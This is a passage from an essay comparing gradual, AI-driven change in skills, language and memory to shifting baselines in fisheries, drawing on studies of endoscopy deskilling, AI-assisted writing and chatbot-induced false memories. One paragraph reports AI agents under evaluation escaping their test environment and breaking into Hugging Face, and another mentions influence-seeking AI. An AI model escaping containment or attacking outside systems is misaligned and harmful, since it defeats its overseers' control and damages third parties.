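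That last argument is nearly the reverse of a shifting baseline. The children Kahn interviewed in Houston did not recognize pollution because they had little experience of clean air, whereas the people in this scenario have known only the better condition and don't realize what it depends on. This doesn't require anyone to forget anything, and a record of the past would not help much. History does offer partial comparisons, though, such as the "rentier states" Kulveit and colleagues cite, which are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and so depend less on their citizens.

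### How AI compares with a shrinking fish stock

The table compares AI-driven drift with the declines of fish and wildlife.

| | Fish and wildlife | AI-driven drift | Easier to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades or centuries | Years, so far | AI |
| Countability | High | High for wages, low for influence or judgment | Fish |
| Existing records | Often begin after large losses | Good for jobs and pay, poor for unaided skill | Depends on the harm |
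| Public attention | Often local | Widespread | AI |
| Sudden events | Few before a collapse | Several, mostly about other harms | Unclear |

AI has spread much faster than most environmental change. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT about three years after OpenAI released it. One generation has not had time to replace another, and nearly every adult who uses ChatGPT remembers working without it. But personal baselines could already have shifted if they move as quickly as they did for the weather in the Twitter study, where temperatures from two to eight years earlier shaped what people found remarkable.

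Children may already have a different baseline from adults. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that younger people, who grew up with talking software, are more likely to think an AI has a mind. Older people who come to that view may find the change more unsettling, because they began with a sharper line between persons and machines. This is only a hypothesis. If it is right, and young people also don't learn that most adults used to draw the line elsewhere, that would be an early sign of generational amnesia.

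By the lag model, fast change should be easier to feel, since the felt shortfall grows with the yearly loss. But the model assumes that people experience the thing that is declining. Someone who always works with AI never experiences their own unaided ability, just as the cod assessors never saw the stock except through the catches of ever more efficient trawlers. Suppose a doctor working alone finds a share s of the growths in patients' bowels, and software catches a share a of the ones the doctor misses. Together they find:

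combined detection = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − a)

Suppose a doctor finds 80 percent of cases and software catches half of the rest, for a combined 90 percent. If the doctor's share then falls to 60 percent while the software improves to catch 80 percent of the rest, the combined figure rises to 92 percent. A hospital that tracked only the combined figure would report progress, and would learn about the doctor's lost skill when the software failed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* similarly criticizes measures that count only what people and AI produce together, because they leave out the slower effect on what people learn.

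Economic change should be harder to overlook. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of US economic output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a lasting fall to 50 percent would stand out in official statistics. They suggest other measures that someone could start tracking now, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of laws, although laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. They admit that many systems have no "external reference points" to show how well those systems serve people, and the dispute between Elin and Ida shows why better measurement would only partly solve that problem.

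Some measures may improve before they get worse. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. The collapse would be obvious, but workers would have the most bargaining power in the earlier years, when their pay gave them the least reason to worry.

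A sudden event such as a break-in is a different kind of warning from a gradual loss of skill, because it has a date, a victim and a culprit that journalists can report. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

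Dramatic incidents might draw attention to slow harms rather than away from them, by making the public more suspicious of AI in general or by leading governments to demand records that reveal slow harms too. Christiano has a different worry, about AI systems that seek influence. If companies keep fixing small failures promptly, there may be no medium-sized failure to alarm anyone before a large one.

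### Lost skill and misjudged effects

Direct evidence about unnoticed harm from AI is limited, but a study of endoscopists shows how such harm could start. Four clinics in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors there performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it.

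The comparison was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The study also measured detection, not awareness, so it doesn't show that the doctors missed the change, though they could easily have done so. The 19 doctors averaged about 34 examinations each without the software in the later period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one. Chance alone commonly shifts such a count by two or three. The loss showed up only when researchers pooled the records of all the clinics, much as averaging over many weather stations reveals a trend that residents can't detect.

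People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought it had shortened the work by 20 percent, but the tasks with AI had taken 19 percent longer.

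That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, although the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR did not trust these figures because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It thought the true speedup was probably larger.

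The first METR trial shows that a person's impression of AI can be very wrong, but it measured a single error, not a decline over time. The follow-up is more relevant to shifting baselines. Researchers need people who will still work without AI in order to learn what it has changed, and within about a year such people had become harder to recruit for some tasks. If this continues, researchers will be unable to measure the old way of working directly, even though everyone involved is old enough to remember it.

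User satisfaction can't be relied on to reveal such harm, because users approved of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially harmful more often than average, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

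A company that trained its AI to earn approval could therefore reinforce the pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless AI responses highly. It sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user. But approval doesn't prove that people overlooked a harm. Some may want to hand over a decision, as people do with doctors and lawyers, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what users did after the conversation.

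### Drift inside AI companies

The organizations that build AI might not notice their own standards declining. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show all four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster and in other industries. Competition puts the burden of proof on people who want to delay a release. Each launch without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide. The companies also write and enforce many of their own safety rules.

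Their comparison with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant concerns the third of these. Before the partial meltdown there in 1979, operators had got used to handling minor faults without reporting or analyzing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings and the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. The existing information had never reached the people who could have used it. Barkett and colleagues think the division between safety teams, product teams and leadership could have the same effect in AI companies.

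The argument is conceptual and rests on analogy. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", because companies' revisions of their safety policies could equally show that they are learning. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. Telling these apart would take many revisions. If rivals launch products in half of all months and a company relaxes its policy eight times, at least six of those changes would fall in launch months by coincidence about 14 percent of the time.

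Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA was. Several safety researchers noticed the risks, resigned and publicly criticized their former employers. One of them, William Saunders, gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough while the pressures stay the same. That may be true, but then the companies' problem is closer to the cod minister's than to that of fishers who have forgotten the old catches.

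### A worried public

Many US adults are worried about AI, including harms that would develop slowly. In June 2025, 50 percent told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. About 53 percent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50 percent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

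The timing fits more than one explanation. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It stayed about the same for the next two years, while AI became more capable and far more common. People may have got used to each new stage, as the lag model predicts, or most of those inclined to worry may already have been worried by 2023.

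In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance such as protest. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that would hold it back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI through a strike. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize.

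This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice. It is weaker against the idea that people would notice but fail to stop the change, since Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss revolt, but they expect AI to make policing so effective that protest would have little effect. Jedlička and Kulveit's group disagree mainly about how much power people would keep.

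Jedlička also points out that AI is spreading at different speeds under different laws, with stricter rules in the European Union than in the United States. If that continues, people in a country that adopts AI quickly who have forgotten how a council or a classroom used to work could visit one in a country that adopts it slowly. This would help only while the differences last, and Christiano and Kulveit et al. both expect competition to penalize countries that hold back.

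Some of the public's concern could be mistaken, because AI's effects on society have features that may make an illusion of decline more likely. Most people learn about these effects from the news, the harms involve strangers, and the standards for what counts as "creative" or "meaningful" can shift. People have also long expected new media to ruin the young. However, the Pew questions about creativity and relationships asked what AI would do in the future, so the answers are forecasts rather than false memories. They may be wrong, but nobody can check them yet.

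Beliefs about what has already happened are easier to test. If a company blames AI for layoffs that resulted from bad decisions, people will attribute to AI a harm it did not cause. Jedlička argues that the actual cause of the layoffs matters less politically than what people blame for them. A false belief can also make a fear come true, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and ruin it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop in education. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which will give employers more reason to use AI.

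People may also judge AI's effects too favorably in their own lives and too harshly in society. The developers in METR's first trial overrated what AI did for their own work, and users gave high ratings to conversations that might harm them, yet half of Americans were more worried than excited about AI. This resembles the results on moral decline, where people thought their own circle had improved while society had got worse. Polls showing widespread worry therefore don't rule out unnoticed drift, because people could still overlook harm in their own lives.

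### Which parts of the comparison hold

Generational amnesia is the weakest part of the comparison for now, because adults remember life before AI tools and can tell children about it. Personal amnesia is plausible but untested. The most direct test would be to ask the same people every year how much help with a letter they consider normal and what level of unaided skill they consider normal, but nobody has done this.

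The closest parallel is the cod assessors of the early 1980s, who had plenty of data but relied on a measure that improved as the stock shrank. Similarly, people's output with AI could rise while their unaided skill falls, and the endoscopy study suggests that this can begin within months. The parallel is much weaker for the loss of political and economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. Many people already worry about AI, so a failure to act on that danger would more likely come from competition, disagreement or lack of power than from a general failure to notice it.

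A fairly simple remedy for skills is to keep measuring them without AI. Suppose a clinic carries out 4,000 colonoscopies a year and does one in ten without the software. It would need about 820 unaided examinations, or two years' worth, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Poland. Ten such clinics pooling their results would need about 11 weeks. They would also need a similar number of examinations from before the software arrived, and some patients in the unaided group might miss out on a better test.

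## How AI may change what people remember and take as normal

A clinic that regularly tests its doctors without AI creates a record that the software has no part in. Similarly, in the fishing village, the decline in cod could not alter the harbor office's logbooks, which still gave an average of 100 kg a day for 1972. Many other records lack this independence, because AI systems now write, summarize and retrieve much of the material from which people learn what is normal. If heavy use of AI changed how people write or think, it could also change the evidence they would need to notice the difference.

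Records were biased long before AI. The officials who recorded floods in imperial China, for example, may have judged each one against the floods of their own lifetimes. But different writers make different mistakes, so historians can check one against another. When millions of people use the same few AI systems, the resulting texts may err in the same direction, and comparing more of them won't cancel out the errors.

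### Text written with AI

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that researchers used AI to help write at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. They adapted a method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. Using 15.1 million abstracts, they calculated how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued. "Delves", for example, was 28 times as common as expected. They combined many such words to produce the estimate.

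That figure is a minimum, because an abstract that AI has edited may contain none of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, tried to get closer to the true share. Let q be the share of texts that contain a certain word, h the share that would contain it if people had written everything unaided, and m the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it. The proportion of AI-assisted texts, β, is then:

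β = (q − h) / (m − h) ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

The value of m is unknown but can't be more than 1, which gives the minimum on the right. In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 percent, so the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. The researchers then searched for the set of words that gave the highest minimum. Nearly every text contained at least one word from the best sets, so m was close to 1 and the minimum should be close to the true share.

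*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different statistical method on other kinds of writing. It estimated the share of text, rather than of documents, that AI had written or substantially changed. The table shows the latest figure for each kind.

| Kind of writing | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
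| Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases (Newswire) | September 2024 | 23.8% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Complaints to a US consumer agency | August 2024 | 17.7% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% of text | Liang and colleagues |
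| Small firms' job postings | October 2023 | 5–10% of text | Liang and colleagues |

The 89 percent figure includes papers whose authors used AI for only a single paragraph, so it does not mean that AI wrote most of the biomedical literature. In random passages of about 255 words, the estimate was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections.

In the complaints and press releases, growth in estimated AI use slowed sharply after late 2023. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether most people inclined to use AI were already doing so or text from newer models had become harder to detect. In biomedical papers, the estimates kept rising through 2025.

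These estimates depend on a baseline, h, that Holzwarth and colleagues calculated from papers published between 2018 and 2022. They acknowledge that it becomes less reliable each year. If AI had led people to use "these" more in their own writing, raising h to 40 percent, the minimum would drop from 25 to 17 percent. Researchers tracking the share of culture that humans create, as Kulveit's group suggests, would face the same difficulty.

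### Words that people pick up

Written text can't show whether a word has entered the writer's own vocabulary, because people can paste it in. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026. They estimated how common a word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that ChatGPT does not favor but whose use had followed the same path before its release.

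Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than this estimate in science and technology podcasts, but only 9 percent more common in a sample covering all kinds of podcast. Its use then fell to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in the general sample. Other words that ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed common.

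Speakers began using "delve" less at about the time people started mocking it as a sign of AI writing. If the mockery caused the drop, the change reversed because people noticed it. But OpenAI's newer models also used the word less, so speakers may just have come across it less often.

In an experiment with 496 people, the same researchers tested whether talking with a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern.

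The experiment ended within one session, and the change in wording, such as saying "mug" instead of "cup", was harmless. People also pick up words from each other without noticing. Still, the experiment shows that someone can adopt a habit from AI without knowing where it came from, which would make the change hard to report in a survey.

### False memories

Chatbots can also change what people remember of an event. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. All but a control group then answered 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. One of these asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot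 that generated its own replies. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people later remembered as true.

| | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Written survey | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The generative chatbot had the largest effect, but the gap between it and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 within a week because the control group's memories got worse. The researchers told this chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on their mistakes, so it is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary assistant. The written survey also shows that a misleading question can distort memory without any AI.

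An assistant that agrees too readily could still do harm in the village. If Marit told it she used to land 200 kg a day and it praised her memory, she would have even less reason to check the logbook.

Phones now offer AI tools that remove people from photographs or improve the weather in them, so photographs may be a less reliable record than they seem. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images and then, after an unrelated task, a second set. One group of 50 saw the originals again, and the other groups saw AI-edited images, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited images. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change.

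People who saw videos of the edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group and were 1.19 times as confident in them. For edits to the surroundings, such as the landscape, the ratio for false memories was 2.2. This is the closest these experiments come to an environmental baseline, since a family album in which every glacier looks healthy could mislead someone about how much ice there used to be. However, the participants had seen each original once, shortly before, and had no personal memories of the places pictured.

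People may also forget what they did themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, they tried to recall whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the chatbot. Compared with work entirely their own, their odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86 percent lower if they had written the sentence with AI, and 95 percent lower if they had used AI for the idea and written the sentence alone.

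Odds make the difference look larger than it is to most readers. If people were right about 95 percent of the ideas in their unaided work, these reductions would mean they were right about 73 percent and 49 percent of the others. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

This finding matters for personal amnesia because people can't judge their unaided ability without knowing which work was theirs. A writer who remembers the chatbot's ideas as their own will set that baseline too high and may not notice when the ability fades. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will set it too low.

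### When texts become more alike

People learn what is normal partly from the variety they encounter. Parducci's range-frequency theory implies that someone who rarely reads anything unusual should find even a mildly odd letter strange. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI and language, cites several experiments in which AI reduced variety. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were also more similar to each other. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

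Each writer in the story experiment could be pleased with their own story, because the loss appears only when someone compares many stories. Holzwarth and colleagues found a related pattern in published papers. Before 2023, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used the telltale words much less than authors in English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the difference had nearly disappeared. This convergence is in vocabulary, and it may help authors whose English used to count against them.

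A more technical worry is model collapse, the loss of variety in a model trained on the output of earlier models. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found in 2024 that rare kinds of content disappear first. For example, suppose 1 in 100 human letters mentions a local custom, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 letters. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, the next model, trained only on those letters, gets no information about the custom.

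The process resembles how baselines were lost between Pauly's generations of fisheries scientists, and the remedy is similar. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. In the example, keeping the original 100 letters keeps at least one letter about the custom in the collection, however many letters the models add.

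Model collapse is a fault in AI models, and people could still read the old letters in the archive. But if they mostly read what AI writes or selects for them, they could lose knowledge of rare customs that the archive still records. The studies of AI-assisted writing were too short to show whether this happens.

### When wording becomes a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose a process, which they call recursive semantic normalization, by which AI wording might go from being common to being a standard that people feel they should meet. AI systems learn from human language and produce new text. People select some of it, reuse it and build it into institutions, which changes the language that other people then learn from. This can happen even if nobody trains another model on the result.

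One proposal includes three signs that AI wording has become a norm. People correct other wording toward it, they expect each other to use it, and institutions write it into templates or rules. In the proposal's example, teachers use AI-generated phrases in feedback and later add them to the marking criteria. A student who writes differently then loses marks, even if nobody remembers that the phrases came from AI.

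Liapis and Panagopoulos also argue that a steady change can add up even when each step is too small to notice, which is close to creeping normality. If AI phrases replaced 5 percent of the remaining older wording each year and stayed in use, slightly less than half of the older wording would be left after 14 years. Unlike shifting baseline syndrome, this idea does not require a decline, since the new wording could be clearer than the old.

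They also list four findings that would count against the account or limit its scope.

| Finding | What it would mean | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Only word choice changes, despite heavy use of AI | The process is real but shallow | Most evidence outside experiments concerns words |
| Language changes as much where AI use is low, or changed before AI arrived | AI is not the cause | The podcast words began to rise around ChatGPT's release |
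| AI wording does not outlast the texts where it first appears | There is no lasting change | "Delve" fell back, but "meticulous" did not |
| AI wording becomes common without the three signs of a norm | People have a new habit, not a new standard | No systematic evidence |

The first and last rows matter most for baselines. A shift in how people define "harm" or "consent" would affect their judgments far more than a fashion for the word "showcase", but Liapis and Panagopoulos say there is no evidence yet of changes in concepts. An absence of measurable change would also be hard to interpret, because if AI only repeated what people would have written anyway, word counts would stay the same even though more of the language depended on AI.

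### Recovering the past with AI

AI can also give people a longer memory. The podcast study, for example, used speech recognition software to transcribe 931,450 episodes. The 824,634 episodes classified as spontaneous conversation last 737,083 hours, and someone who listened for 2,000 hours a year would need about 370 years to hear them all. The software took about two minutes per hour of audio, so one graphics processor could transcribe them in roughly 1,000 days and a hundred processors in about ten.

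The resulting transcripts are a searchable record of how people talked before and after ChatGPT's release, which nobody could have compiled by hand. The transcription software gets about 5 percent of words wrong on standard English recordings, but the researchers used the same version for every year, so its errors should not create a trend.

In YouTube's transcripts, "um" became suspiciously common from about May 2020. The most likely explanation is that YouTube had switched to software that wrote down filler words. A historian who trusted those transcripts might have concluded that people had suddenly become more hesitant.

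The same problem could arise with the harbor logbooks. Suppose software misreads 5 percent of the entries, half of them as ten times too large and half as ten times too small. The average catch will be about 20 percent too high. If the errors are equally common in every year, the percentage decline will still be right. But if they occur only on the oldest pages, where the ink has faded, a catch that never changed will appear to have dropped by 17 percent. To guard against this, someone should check a random sample of pages from each period by hand.

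AI could also help by answering questions. If Johan asked an assistant what a normal catch was, it could give him the 1995 average of 60 kg, which he had forgotten, along with the logbook page. But if it summarized only recent reports, it would confirm his answer of 35 kg. The experiment with the pre-1930 language model showed that such conversations can change how people see the past, but it did not show that they make people's view of the past more accurate.

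### What a test would need

None of these studies measured whether a society's baseline has moved. People have adopted some of AI's words, and a chatbot can make them misremember a robbery for at least a week, but neither result shows that they have forgotten what life was like before AI. The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas in ordinary life someone who misremembers an event can often ask a friend who remembers it better.

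Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that researchers may need to follow people's interactions with AI over longer periods. To test for a shifting baseline, researchers could first measure something ordinary, such as how long people take to write a letter of complaint without AI. Each year they would ask the same people how long the task normally takes now and how long it took when the study began. The table shows invented answers, in minutes.

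| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal now, heavy AI users | 60 | 15 |
| Normal now, light AI users | 60 | 45 |
| Normal at the start, heavy AI users | 60 | 35 |
| Normal at the start, light AI users | 60 | 55 |

The first two rows might be accurate, since letters really would take less time. The last two would be evidence of personal amnesia, because heavy users misremember the starting point by 25 minutes and light users by only 5. Asking a new group of 18-year-olds the same question about the start of the study each year would show whether young people learn about conditions they never experienced.

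Heavy users of AI might have worse memories for other reasons. To address this, researchers could compare institutions that adopted AI at different times or that restrict it, as Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest for studying language. To find out whether AI-written material is responsible, researchers could also randomly assign participants to read either original documents about the past or AI summaries of them, then test both groups a year later.

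Such a study would be slow but not especially large. If changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, researchers would need about 250 people in each group at the end for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-minute difference. If 10 percent dropped out each year for ten years, they would need to start with about 720 in each group. They would need more people if whole schools or companies adopted AI together, since people in the same place tend to change in similar ways.
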